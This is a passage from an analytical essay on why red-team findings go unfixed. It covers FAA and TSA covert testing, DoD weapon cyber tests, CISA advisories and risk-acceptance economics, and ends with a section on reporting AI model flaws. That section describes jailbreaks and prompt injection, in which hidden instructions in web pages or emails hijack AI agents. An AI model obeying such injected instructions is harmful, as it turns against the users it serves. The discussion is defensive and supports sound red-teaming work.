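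The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Zenko drew on seventeen case studies and over two hundred interviews with red teamers, according to *Think Like the Enemy, Urges Zenko in New Book on Red Teams* (2015), a press release from the Council on Foreign Relations, where he then worked. Interviews can show what practitioners believe, but not whether organisations that follow the six principles fix more findings than those that don't. Zenko notes in *Red Team Wisdom From Experts* that government restrictions and non-disclosure agreements prevent much openness, and he said at the launch that consultants tell only their success stories. He now runs red-team exercises for a consulting firm's clients, and he explains in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (2025) that these mostly test business strategies and decisions rather than physical security such as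 checkpoints.

His account of the FAA also leans towards Dzakovic's side. At the launch he called Dzakovic the head of the Red Team, though Boivin managed it, and said the team had done its work correctly and reported to the right people. The Inspector General, however, thought the team needed proper operating procedures and more aggressive tests.

The principles are also too general to serve as a charter. Flynn could have agreed to all six in 1994 without requiring anyone to track findings. A charter has to specify who does what, and five choices matter most.

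Zenko warns that a team too far from the organisation gets ignored and a team too close to it adopts its culture. The FAA's team reported to the division that also ran the field inspections, so its worst results reflected badly on its own superiors. Moving the team to an outside auditor would have removed that conflict, but the auditor couldn't have ordered fixes. One solution is to send every report at the same time to the manager who can order the fix and to someone more senior whose own performance doesn't depend on the result. The manager then has to answer in writing by a set date. Some managers will resent this and commission fewer tests, so the more senior person should also approve the team's yearly plan.

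To stay independent, the red team should choose its own methods and write its own reports. Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, holds that red-team tests should be independent, unannounced and close to what a motivated attacker would do. If there is a practical reason to give notice, such as broken machines, the manager should record the reason, who was told and when, and send the record to the senior recipient. Zenko prefers staff who serve on a red team for a limited time, because they still care about the institution and have no profit motive. But they may go back to work for managers they have embarrassed, so the charter should also protect their next posting.

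A red team needs to get into the places it tests, which may require someone else's consent. The FAA needed permission from host governments for its foreign tests, and some refused. The team also needs to see what happened to its earlier findings, including the replies from whoever had to fix them. Sending the Red Team copies of the airlines' letters would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented some of Dzakovic's suspicions. In return, Zenko advises, the team should learn beforehand what the organisation has the means to change, and deliver a short list in order of priority.

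The team should have **a right to retest** without the permission of the department that failed, and its method should be at least as hard as the original one. The Inspector General advised the new agency to adopt detailed operating procedures, apply test results to training and technology, and give feedback to testers, but his three recommendations didn't include an explicit right to retest. A team of eight can't revisit everything and still look for new weaknesses, but it can retest a random sample. If managers declare 40 findings fixed and a fifth of the fixes don't work, retesting 10 at random will catch at least one bad fix about 92% of the time. The team should also retest the worst failures, whether or not they are in the sample.

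A realistic test doesn't have to be grounds for a fine, but it should oblige someone to act. If an existing rule covers the weakness, inspectors should run a standard test within a fixed time, and that test can support a penalty. If no rule covers it, the regulator should decide in writing whether to change the rules. For example, the FAA could have told airlines that screeners must find devices in normally cluttered bags, without saying when or how it would check. Airlines would then have trained for that standard, and the Red Team would have had to move on to something harder. A company can do the same with its own security policy or its supplier contracts. When a weakness breaks no existing rule, the policy's owner has to either change the policy or sign a decision not to.

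## Getting the report to the people who must act

The FAA's findings didn't reach the right people, mainly because nobody had decided who should get them. An organisation can also withhold a report on purpose, often for a good reason, because attackers could use a description of an unrepaired weakness. But a rule that keeps the report from attackers can also keep it from the people who would fix the weakness. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), imposed such a rule on the results of covert airport tests.

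### From an urgent letter to a list of 13 readers

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami. Because of that attempt, TSA required passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints from 2006. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the requirement on 8 July 2025. WTOP reports that the department expected shorter waits and no loss of security, thanks to newer technology and several layers of screening.

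Auditors working for the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, then tried to get simulated weapons and explosives through checkpoints. On 26 August, seven weeks after the announcement, Cuffari sent Noem a "seven-day letter" about a finding that needed swift correction, according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The letter gets its name from the seven days that the Inspector General Act gives an agency head to pass it to Congress.

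On 18 September Noem signed a memorandum limiting who could see the results. The department classified the key finding as Top Secret and allowed 13 people to read it: three members of Congress, seven DHS employees, two of Cuffari's staff and one person in the Executive Office of the President. The list included nobody from TSA's leadership. Anyone not on it needed Noem's written permission. These details come from Cuffari's letters, which CBS News' *A security warning, buried* quotes at length.

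Cuffari asked the department several times to lift the limit so that his staff could discuss the finding with TSA, but it did not answer. It also sent no technical comments on his draft. He issued the final report on 1 November. TSA had until 30 January 2026 to file a "management decision", a formal statement of whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do about them, but did not file one.

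Noem had testified under oath that the department had carried out "all of the recommendations". Cuffari's office was responsible for checking the fixes. On 4 March he wrote to Ha Nguyen McNeill, TSA's acting head, that neither the department nor TSA had given his office any information, written or oral, to support Noem's claim. His memo doesn't rule out that some fixes had been made.

President Trump announced Noem's dismissal the next day. On 3 April Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that TSA bring back the old rule as a compensating measure until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix. TSA could have restored the rule in August without buying new scanners, but that would have meant reversing a popular decision by the Secretary, who also controlled who could read the finding.

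### What the letters establish

Cuffari's letters are good evidence for the 13-person list and the missing response. The test findings are less certain because the report is still secret. The claim that the body scanners can't scan shoes comes from the Wall Street Journal, and accounts of its reporting differ on how many scanners have this fault. Duckworth's letter says "certain" scanners do, while The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*, citing the newspaper's unnamed sources, says "most" do. TSA could add an extra check at the affected lanes if only some scanners have the fault, but if most do, it probably needs to bring back the old rule or get many new machines.

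The evidence about motive also comes from anonymous sources. The Journal's sources said Noem's office raised the classification to keep the findings from becoming public. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* cites a person briefed on the shoes decision, who said TSA was not directly consulted beforehand. The letters show that the restriction stopped Cuffari's staff from working with TSA, but they don't show that anyone intended this.

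It isn't clear how much TSA's leaders knew. In her letter, Duckworth reminds McNeill that she had testified to reading the final report in November and agreeing with its findings and recommendations. That seems to conflict with the account that TSA could not see the report. Both could be true if McNeill read a version without the Top Secret finding, or if Noem later gave her permission to read it. But telling Congress that she agreed didn't commit TSA to any particular change or deadline.

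### The department's defence

Spokespeople for DHS and TSA called the report misleading, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* (2026). They said that the agencies had taken all the recommended steps, that the policy rested on careful risk assessments (some from earlier administrations), and that more than 1,000 red-team tests showed airports were no less safe.

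The argument from layers of screening is reasonable, because a scanner that can't see into shoes matters less if another check, such as a swab for explosive traces, would catch the same device. The 1,000 tests are weaker evidence, because the department didn't say how many involved shoes or how many the screeners passed. If 50 of the tests involved shoes, and the screeners missed all 50 but caught 90% of the rest, the overall detection rate would still be 85.5%.

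The department could have shown Cuffari its evidence without revealing anything to attackers. But the two were in a wider dispute over his access to its records. Cuffari listed eleven cases of blocked access in a letter to Congress on 2 March, which Peters (2026) attached to his own letter to the department. He explained that the law allows an inspector general to be refused access only if a statute expressly limits it or the Secretary invokes a national-security power. If she uses that power, she must give him written notice of her reasons, and he must then inform the President and Congress. Cuffari said he had never received such a notice.

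James Percival, general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), warned Inspector General Joseph Cuffari that complaining to Congress about access could be "bad faith", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Announces Investigation of Potential Obstruction of DHS Inspector General's Oversight*. Senator Gary Peters called this a threat. In the department's favour, Cuffari also wrote in his letter that Percival's office had asked him to include its letter if he went to Congress.

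The notice requirement covers records that a department keeps from its inspector general, but Noem's memorandum limited whom the inspector general could tell. A similar notice requirement for restrictions on sharing test reports would be a sensible safeguard. A Secretary could still restrict a dangerous finding, but she would have to give written reasons, and Congress would learn of the restriction at once.

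### Since April 2026

The shoes-on policy was still in force in September 2026, when TSA's administrator, Cummins, defended layered screening in CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*. In November, Representative Eli Crane called a classified briefing on the subject "very concerning". Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, replied at a House hearing that the agency had never put travellers at risk (Price, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*, 18 November 2026).

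There was still no public sign of a management decision, an end to the 13-person limit, or a retest. The department may have done some of this in secret.

### Who needs which version

Everyone who has to order, design or carry out a repair needs the full description of the weakness. At TSA, these people include the head of the agency, the staff who write screening procedures and the engineers responsible for the scanners.

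Adding readers makes a leak more likely. If each reader has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the report (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is about 6% with 13 readers and about 18% with 40. The added risk is worth accepting if the 27 extra people include the only ones who can fix the problem. The short list didn't keep the secret anyway. By early March 2026, newspapers had described the supposed weakness, while Cuffari's office was still waiting for permission to discuss it with TSA.

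The people who fix a weakness rarely need to know who the testers are or how they disguise themselves. In a 2009 report, the inspector general wrote about a TSA message that had warned staff about covert testers and described them, including a mismatched photograph on one tester's ID. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, a senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that it had compromised the tests. A red team can reduce this risk by describing the weakness in one document and its own methods in another. The repair staff should still get enough detail about the method to reproduce the failure.

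A summary is often enough for overseers. In September 2026 the inspector general's office published one about a contractor that could copy images of passengers' identity documents from checkpoint machines. The public version leaves out how many passengers were affected, at which airports and when, according to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*. A member of Congress can still learn that TSA had no clear policy on the contractor's access, and ask whether it has one now. But the urgency of the problem is hard to judge without the missing details, so a few overseers should be able to read the whole report. During the shoes dispute, Senator Chuck Grassley said that even Congress's own auditors, at the Government Accountability Office, couldn't obtain the report at issue.

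The testers should also write the summary themselves. Former officials who had overseen earlier covert tests told CBS News they were surprised that DHS lawyers, rather than the inspector general, had briefed members of Congress. A department's lawyers have an interest in making a finding sound minor, even if they describe it accurately.

The DHS Office of Inspector General can publish nearly all of a report when the details would do little to help attackers, as it did in 2026 with an audit of who had access to TSA's computer systems. TSA agreed with all five recommendations and had already corrected the accounts that the auditors flagged, according to ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026). This doesn't show that openness caused the fix, because correcting account permissions is fairly easy and didn't require reversing a decision that the Secretary had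 announced at a press conference.

### Reports held by lawyers

A company that commissions a penetration test through a lawyer can claim legal privilege to withhold the report from people who sue it. The best argument for this is that testers may tone down a report if they expect opposing lawyers to read it, and companies with the same worry may not order the test at all.

Sharing a report widely can weaken the claim that it is legally protected from disclosure. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. A cautious lawyer will therefore want few people to read such a report, but CIS advises organisations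 to go through test results with all the IT and security staff who have responsibilities for them.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than sixty interviews, found that lawyers often told breach investigators to make no recommendations and sometimes kept the report from the client's IT staff. The paper studied investigations after a breach, so the problem may be milder for tests that a company orders before any breach.

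A company can reduce the conflict by separating legal advice from technical facts. The lawyer keeps the assessment of what the company might owe and to whom, and the engineers get a list of weaknesses with the evidence and steps to reproduce each one. US privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff may well obtain the list. That risk is a reason to fix the weaknesses, but a company that expects to leave most of them unfixed will see it as a reason not to write the list.

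### When testers go outside

If the official route fails, a tester can take the finding to someone outside the chain of command, as Dzakovic did at the FAA. US law protects federal employees who reveal a substantial and specific danger to public safety. If the information is classified, the law protects a report to an inspector general or the Special Counsel, but not one to a newspaper.

Telling a reporter can get a decision reversed quickly, but the person who does it may lose their job. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that TSA planned to take marshals off some long flights to save on hotels. Members of Congress protested, and TSA dropped the plan within a day. It fired MacLean in 2006 for the disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that federal whistleblower law could protect what he did, because a TSA regulation had forbidden the disclosure but no statute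 had.

Official recipients are more likely to keep a secret, but they can be slow. In a letter to the DHS inspector general, the advocacy group Empower Oversight (2025) complained that his office had apparently never answered allegations about a TSA surveillance programme, and said the whistleblower had then gone to a senator. Congress can also struggle to get information. Good Morning America reported that, in an earlier case, a House committee spent nearly two years asking DHS for documents about reported retaliation against whistleblowers before it subpoenaed one of the department's lawyers.

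Disclosure is a poor substitute for a working reporting channel because it depends on one person's willingness to risk a career. It also gives outsiders only one person's view of the evidence, and that person may not know that a fix is already under way. A red team's charter can make escalation less risky by naming an outside recipient in advance and letting the team report there whenever a response is overdue, so that a tester who escalates is following procedure.

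### Does publicity produce fixes?

An earlier episode at TSA suggests that a leak can get findings acted on. In 2015, screeners missed mock weapons or explosives in the vast majority of covert tests, and the results leaked. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered mass retraining and an overhaul of screening procedures. Defense Daily reported that John Roth, then inspector general, told a House subcommittee that a recent round of tests had surprised neither his office nor TSA, whose own tests had given similar results. He probably meant the same round. If so, TSA had known about the problem before the leak, and it took public embarrassment to get the overhaul.

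But the shoes-on policy stayed in place through months of bad publicity. To end it, Noem would have had to admit a mistake, whereas Johnson could order retraining without giving up a policy of his own.

The evidence is better for software, because researchers have reported thousands of flaws to the companies that can fix them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compares how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. On any given day, a patch was nearly 2.5 times as likely after publication as before. The study is observational, so the flaws that became public early may have differed in other ways.

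Publication may not be worthwhile even if it speeds up the patch. If the daily chance of a fix is constant and publication multiplies it by 2.5, a flaw that would have stayed open for 100 days on average stays open for 40. Publication then reduces the expected number of attacks before the fix only if it multiplies the daily rate of attack by less than 2.5. For a flaw that attackers would otherwise never notice, the increase could easily be larger. And a patch protects only the customers who install it, which many are slow to do.

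A publication deadline gives a vendor a reason to fix a flaw quickly without first revealing it to attackers. The researcher reports the flaw privately and promises to publish it after a fixed time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. It reported 376 flaws under this rule between 2019 and 2021, and vendors had fixed 351 of them (93%) by early 2022. Their average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 in three years.

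This is far above the 52% of high-risk findings that Cobalt's customers resolve, but the comparison overstates the deadline's effect. Project Zero deals mostly with large software companies repairing their own products, and its reports are unusually good. It also has no control group of flaws reported without a deadline. Vendors can usually meet a 90-day limit, and the earlier study makes it plausible that fear of publication is part of the reason.

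Airport security couldn't copy the rule exactly. A vendor can send out a patch overnight, but replacing scanners takes years. Publishing the details on day 90 would leave passengers exposed until the scanners were replaced. An inspector general also can't lawfully publish a Top Secret finding.

Inspector General Cuffari could announce publicly that a response is due. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, product, report date and deadline, with no technical details. Cuffari's office could have announced on 1 November 2025 that it had sent TSA a report on checkpoint screening and that a response was due by 30 January, and on 31 January that none had come. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from either notice. For this to work, the Secretary must not be able to block the notices, and the inspector general should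 be able to extend the deadline when TSA can show him a repair in progress.

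## Disputed findings and accepted risks in weapons and networks

A manager who has read the report and could order a repair may instead reject the finding as false, lower its severity rating until no deadline applies, or agree that the weakness is real and accept the risk. Any of these decisions may be right, but each is also a convenient way to avoid paying for a repair.

Some of the best-documented examples come from the US Department of Defense (DoD). Its testers attack weapons and networks, but the programme offices that develop the weapons and the commands that run the networks are responsible for dealing with the findings.

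### When the owner calls the test unrealistic

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on reports of cyber tests on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviews with officials from nine programme offices. Testers had routinely found weaknesses that could stop a weapon from doing its job. GAO picked the programmes for variety, so its examples don't give a rate for all US weapons.

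Some officials whose systems had failed doubted the results. Officials from one programme said the testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another objected that testers had asked for details of the system's design, and thought a test was unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to point out the problem areas. The testers and officials at the National Security Agency dismissed these complaints. They said that adversaries don't face a test team's limits on time and money, and that the extra help lets a short test imitate a moderate to advanced attacker.

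The testers have the better argument, though it doesn't cover every case. Most of the tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, while a determined adversary could spend years on it. It is therefore fair to give testers a design document that a spy could steal in that time, but not a password that no outsider could plausibly get, unless the test simulates an attack by a disloyal insider.

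The test shows how likely an attack is to work once the attacker has the access it requires, while the owner's objection is about how likely he is to get that access. If the attack works 90% of the time and the owner thinks an adversary has a 10% chance of getting the access in a given year, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 9%. The owner can therefore be right that the testers had generous help and still need to fix the weakness.

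The tests were also unrealistic in ways that favoured the systems' owners, so an official who mentions only the help testers received gives an incomplete account. One system ran partly on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack. Another team couldn't attack through classified networks.

Owners also object that an existing control would stop the attack. Officials at one agency told GAO they were confident in their systems' security, but they could offer only a list of controls and no test results. One weapon limited what each user could do, but it sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. A good general record also doesn't mean a specific finding is wrong. CISA (2023) reported that its red team gained lasting access to a large organisation with "a mature cyber posture" and moved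 between its sites.

The owner may also say that his staff would notice an attack. In one of the weapons tests, staff noticed nothing for several weeks. In another, testers rebooted the system to interrupt its mission, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

### Findings that everyone agreed with

One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. The programme's officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had put it in place. They blamed contractor error and didn't claim that the findings were wrong. In a different test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

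The contractor may well have been at fault, but that doesn't explain why the programme office learned of the problem only from the next test team. An office that agrees with a finding but never checks the repair ends up with the same weakness as one that rejects the finding. The 1 in 20 figure comes from a single striking case, and GAO cautions that a weakness found during development may be gone by the time a weapon enters service.

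DoD made a similar mistake with its own plans. GAO reported in 2017 that the department's Principal Cyber Advisor had closed the cyber strategy's task of assessing weapon systems. GAO recommended changing the criteria for closing tasks to reflect whether the tasks had been completed.

The US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) reported in December 2012 that the many commands and agencies it audited weren't fixing red-team findings effectively or recording them in the required "plan of action and milestones", a list of open weaknesses with steps and dates for repair. The organisations agreed with every recommendation, but DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that they still weren't consistently fixing or recording vulnerabilities, even those from the first audit.

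The sample came from military exercises, operational tests and assessments of individual agencies. The public summary lists vulnerabilities that the organisations had mitigated, partly mitigated or not mitigated, but does not give the number in each group. Its only count is for Southern Command, which runs US military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. The command sent screenshots, policies and procedures to support its work on 19 of 41 vulnerabilities (46%). This figure counts evidence submitted, so the number of vulnerabilities actually fixed could be higher or lower. A separate DoD OIG project, *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020), covered vulnerabilities found in tests of systems the department was buying, but the office appears to have terminated it.

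The organisations failed to act because they had not worked out what a vulnerability would do to their mission, set priorities for spending on repairs, or passed the results to everyone concerned. No office in the department was responsible for making sure they acted. The quality of the red teams' evidence had little to do with the inaction. An owner who hasn't worked out what an attack would do to the mission has no basis for downgrading a finding to minor.

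DoD OIG classed 13 of its 14 recommendations as "resolved" but still open. "Resolved" here seems to mean only that managers and auditors agree on what to do, unlike in Cobalt's figures. The Army official who answered the other recommendation neither agreed nor disagreed, but DoD OIG closed it because he had sent documents showing that the agency it concerned regularly scanned for wireless devices. As of June 2026, DoD OIG still listed four recommendations as open, including Southern Command's and one that asked for an analysis of how many red teams the department needs.

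### An accepted risk that an outsider exploited

An advisory that CISA published in November 2024 describes a critical infrastructure organisation that had several chances to correct its leaders' misjudgment of a known weakness. Its security staff had warned managers about outdated software on a web server, and the managers accepted the risk. The staff then set up a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to find and report flaws, and a participant used the weakness to break in.

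This won the managers' support, and the organisation put a web application firewall, which can filter out malicious requests, in front of the server as a compensating measure. But the staff set it to monitoring mode, so it could only record attacks, not block them. According to CISA, they either had no process for testing whether such measures worked or didn't follow it properly.

CISA's red team later found that the server had a web shell, a hidden program that lets an attacker run commands. It was probably left over from the disclosure programme. The team got in through the web shell and about two weeks later controlled a server that manages logins for the whole Windows network. The team reached several sensitive business systems but found no path to the devices that control physical equipment.

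The managers' first decision may have been reasonable given what they knew. After an outsider broke in, they could no longer treat an attack as unlikely, and they supported a safeguard. The later failure was mostly technical, and someone could have found it in an afternoon by sending the firewall a harmless imitation of the attack.

The case also shows how easily managers can underestimate a loss. To expel the red team from one management server, the defenders would have had to shut it down, which would have taken hundreds of systems offline. An estimate that covers only stolen data leaves out this outage.

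### What it costs to decline a fix

CISA doesn't report what odds or losses the managers assumed, so it isn't clear whether they misjudged them or had too little reason to care. A hypothetical example shows how the second can happen.

Suppose a fix costs $2 million, and without it there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that costs the organisation $30 million. The expected loss is $1.5 million a year, or $3 million over two years, so a fix that works would leave the organisation $1 million better off over that period. But the manager who owns the system has to pay for the whole fix from his own budget, while other departments would bear four-fifths of the loss. His share of the expected loss over two years is only $0.6 million, so he declines to spend $2 million on the fix.

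The manager can believe everything the red team tells him and still decline. Over two years, the fix is worth its cost to the organisation if the yearly chance of an attack is above 3.3%, but it is worth it to him only above 16.7%. If the chance is between those figures, he will turn down a fix the organisation should make, even if he judges the risk correctly. A better demonstration by the red team won't change that, but sharing the cost might. If a central budget paid four-fifths of the cost, his share would be $0.4 million and he would have a reason to go ahead.

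Accepting a risk one year at a time can hide its total cost. A manager who signs for one year might decline a $2 million fix because it exceeds that year's expected loss of $1.5 million, even if he bears all of the loss. If he does the same every year and the system stays in service for five, the expected loss adds up to $7.5 million. It is better to compare fixing now with fixing in a year. Waiting a year saves only the return on $2 million, perhaps $0.1 million, and costs $1.5 million in expected loss. Waiting makes sense if the organisation is about to retire the system or a much cheaper repair will soon be available.

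The 5% is bound to be a guess. If the true figure is 2%, the expected loss over two years is $1.2 million and the organisation is right to decline. But the two sides only have to agree on whether the figure is above or below 3.3%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact number.

A compensating measure also changes the result. A firewall that halves the risk reduces the two-year expected loss to $1.5 million, so the $2 million fix is no longer worth buying over that period. But a firewall in monitoring mode leaves the loss close to $3 million unless someone watches the alerts and reacts quickly, so the decision can depend on whether anyone has tested the firewall.

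Expected losses are a poor guide when the worst case is ruin or death. If a $30 million loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm should pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. How much risk a weapon's crew should bear can't be decided by price.

### Who should sign, and for how long

The person who signs a risk acceptance should be the most junior manager whose responsibilities cover the whole loss and who could pay for the fix. In the example, that is whoever is in charge of all the departments that would suffer, not the system's owner. DoD OIG similarly advised commands to put any vulnerability they couldn't fix immediately on a "command-approved" plan, which seems to require more than the IT department's approval.

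Sending every risk acceptance to the chief executive would be worse, because someone who gets 300 a quarter will sign without reading. Owners should be able to accept risks whose losses stay inside their own departments. Requiring a signature from every department involved would also be slow, and CISA (2024) found in its test of a federal agency that bureaucratic processes and decentralised teams hindered the defenders.

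The red team shouldn't sign off on accepted risks either. It has the opposite bias, because it doesn't pay for repairs and looks bad if an attacker exploits a flaw it agreed to leave open. It should be able to record its own severity rating and any disagreement where the signer can't edit them. If the loss would fall mainly on customers or the public rather than the organisation, that is an argument for regulators who can set binding deadlines.

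There is no good evidence on how long a risk acceptance should last, but 90 days seems reasonable for a high-risk weakness and a year for others. The acceptance should end early if someone exploits the weakness, if the system gets new connections, or if the compensating measure fails a test. In CISA's case, the first condition would have required a new decision as soon as the outsider broke in.

Renewing a risk acceptance can become routine. Two rules would make that harder. If nobody renews an acceptance, the finding should go back on the overdue list at its original severity. A second renewal should need a more senior signature, on a form showing the date of the first acceptance and the expected loss since then.

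### Evidence that should settle a dispute

A sound objection to a finding usually implies a prediction that another test could check. If an owner says the firewall would have stopped the attack, the red team can repeat the attack and see whether the firewall stops it.

| Owner's objection | What should settle it |
|---|---|
| The testers had access that no attacker could get | A repeat without that access, or a plausible way for an attacker to get it |
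| An existing control would stop the attack | The same attack against the control in its everyday settings |
| Staff would notice in time | An unannounced repeat that measures how long they take |
| The weakness is already gone | A retest with the original attack and a variation |
| The damage would be small | An estimate from the people who depend on the system |
| The fix costs too much | A signed risk acceptance, since this doesn't dispute the finding |

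An owner is probably evading the finding if he refuses the test, raises a new objection each time he loses, or calls the test unrealistic but can't say which part was. Red teams can be evasive as well. They should give the owner enough evidence to reproduce the attack, list all the help they had, and withdraw the finding if it fails a fair retest. That may take more than one repeat, since an attack that works half the time is still dangerous.

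When a finding is disputed, someone who neither runs the system nor belongs to the red team should decide by a fixed date whether the evidence settles the dispute. Until then the finding should keep its original rating, so that system owners don't benefit from delay. If another test would cost more than the repair, the organisation should make the repair.

Some systems are hard to test again. GAO found that some weapons had gone without cyber tests because officials feared testing would interfere with operations. Testing a laboratory copy can help, but one team that did this had to simulate the weapon's outside communications, which gives the owner another reason to doubt the result. Disputes over whether an AI model's behaviour is a flaw are even harder to resolve, because another test may not settle them.

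### Fewer testers to argue with

Testers also need enough staff and rank to press a finding. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee weapons tests independently of the armed services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. It had 94 staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

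Authorised civilian posts at the office fell from 126 to 30, according to GAO figures cited in a letter from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The starting figure probably includes some vacant posts. Programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, so the number per authorised civilian post rose from 2.1 to 5.8. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which would mean 3.8 programmes per post if all 45 were civilians.

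GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO didn't report any weapon that had failed for this reason, and people who have just lost most of their colleagues may overstate the danger. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Military Times reported that new units for cyber and space filled their posts faster than most of the office. Oversight of cyber tests may therefore have suffered less than the totals suggest.

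The loss of senior posts may matter more in a dispute. The office's deputy directors had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the armed services. Hegseth's reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the deputies' roles to staff who supervise nobody. A general who thinks a test was unrealistic now argues with someone of much lower rank. The director told GAO he was trying to turn the roles into senior supervisory posts.

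A programme can also avoid disputes over findings by avoiding the tests. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 weapons efforts using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Staff were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some testing requirements.

DOT&E still issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. It reported that it had too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command's main set of systems for cyber operations would keep working under cyber attack, and it repeated recommendations from the two previous years. Repeating them at least lets outsiders see that a problem is still open. But according to the letter, the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July 2026. The signatories asked Hegseth to restore them.

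The civilian side lost testers too, though it is less clear how many. Christopher Chenoweth, a penetration tester on a CISA contract, wrote in March 2025 that the government had cut his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second team (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*). CISA denied that it had "laid off" its red team, saying it had ended contracts to remove duplicated work. Both accounts can be true, since contractors aren't employees. CISA laid off more staff that October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland's Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). The number of red-team assessments CISA completed before and after the cuts would measure the loss better than either side's description of the contracts.

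## Reporting flaws in AI models when the developer may disagree

Repeating the attack usually settles a dispute over a software flaw. With an AI model, an attack that worked for the red team may fail when the developer tries it, or it may work every time without persuading the developer that the model has a flaw.

### Why another test may not settle it

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a dangerous answer on the next. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google's review of its first year of paying outsiders to report flaws in its AI products, reports that closely related models also respond differently and that a flaw may disappear and come back as Google changes a model's training. When staff can't reproduce a reported flaw, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken,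 or the flaw appears once in a hundred tries and they should keep going.

A developer who reproduces the behaviour still needs to know what the model should have done. Nobody has to write down that a login page should keep out people without a password, but it is less obvious whether a model should help a stranger look for security holes in code. The code's owner needs that help to fix them, a thief could use the same answer to break in, and the model usually can't distinguish between them.

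A developer may see a jailbreak as a flaw to fix, as misuse for its policy staff to handle, or as expected behaviour. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which often comes with a useful feature and calls for protection against large-scale misuse. Google's (2023) criteria for AI reports also excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools.

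Google had practical reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty. Jailbreaks mostly affect the user's own session, there may be infinitely many, and it's hard to tell whether two are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify having no way to report one, because someone who gets weapons instructions in his own session can hurt people who have never used the product.

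### Three successes in 100 trials

Suppose a tester runs an attack 100 times and it works 3 times. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 1% to 8.5% by Wilson's method. Over a million attempts under the same conditions, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 successes, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10,000 to 85,000.

If an attack works 3% of the time, a developer who tries it 10 times has a 74% chance of never seeing it work (0.97¹⁰ = 0.737). For a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the developer needs 99 attempts, or about 300 if the attack works 1% of the time. Testers should report the number of attempts as well as the successes, along with the model version and settings, and so should developers who reply that they couldn't reproduce the attack.

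How much a 3% success rate matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs one dangerous answer can keep asking, and has a 95% chance of getting it within 100 attempts unless the developer notices and closes the account. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. If a million agents each read those instructions once, the attacker hijacks about 30,000 of them, though each user faces only a 3% risk.

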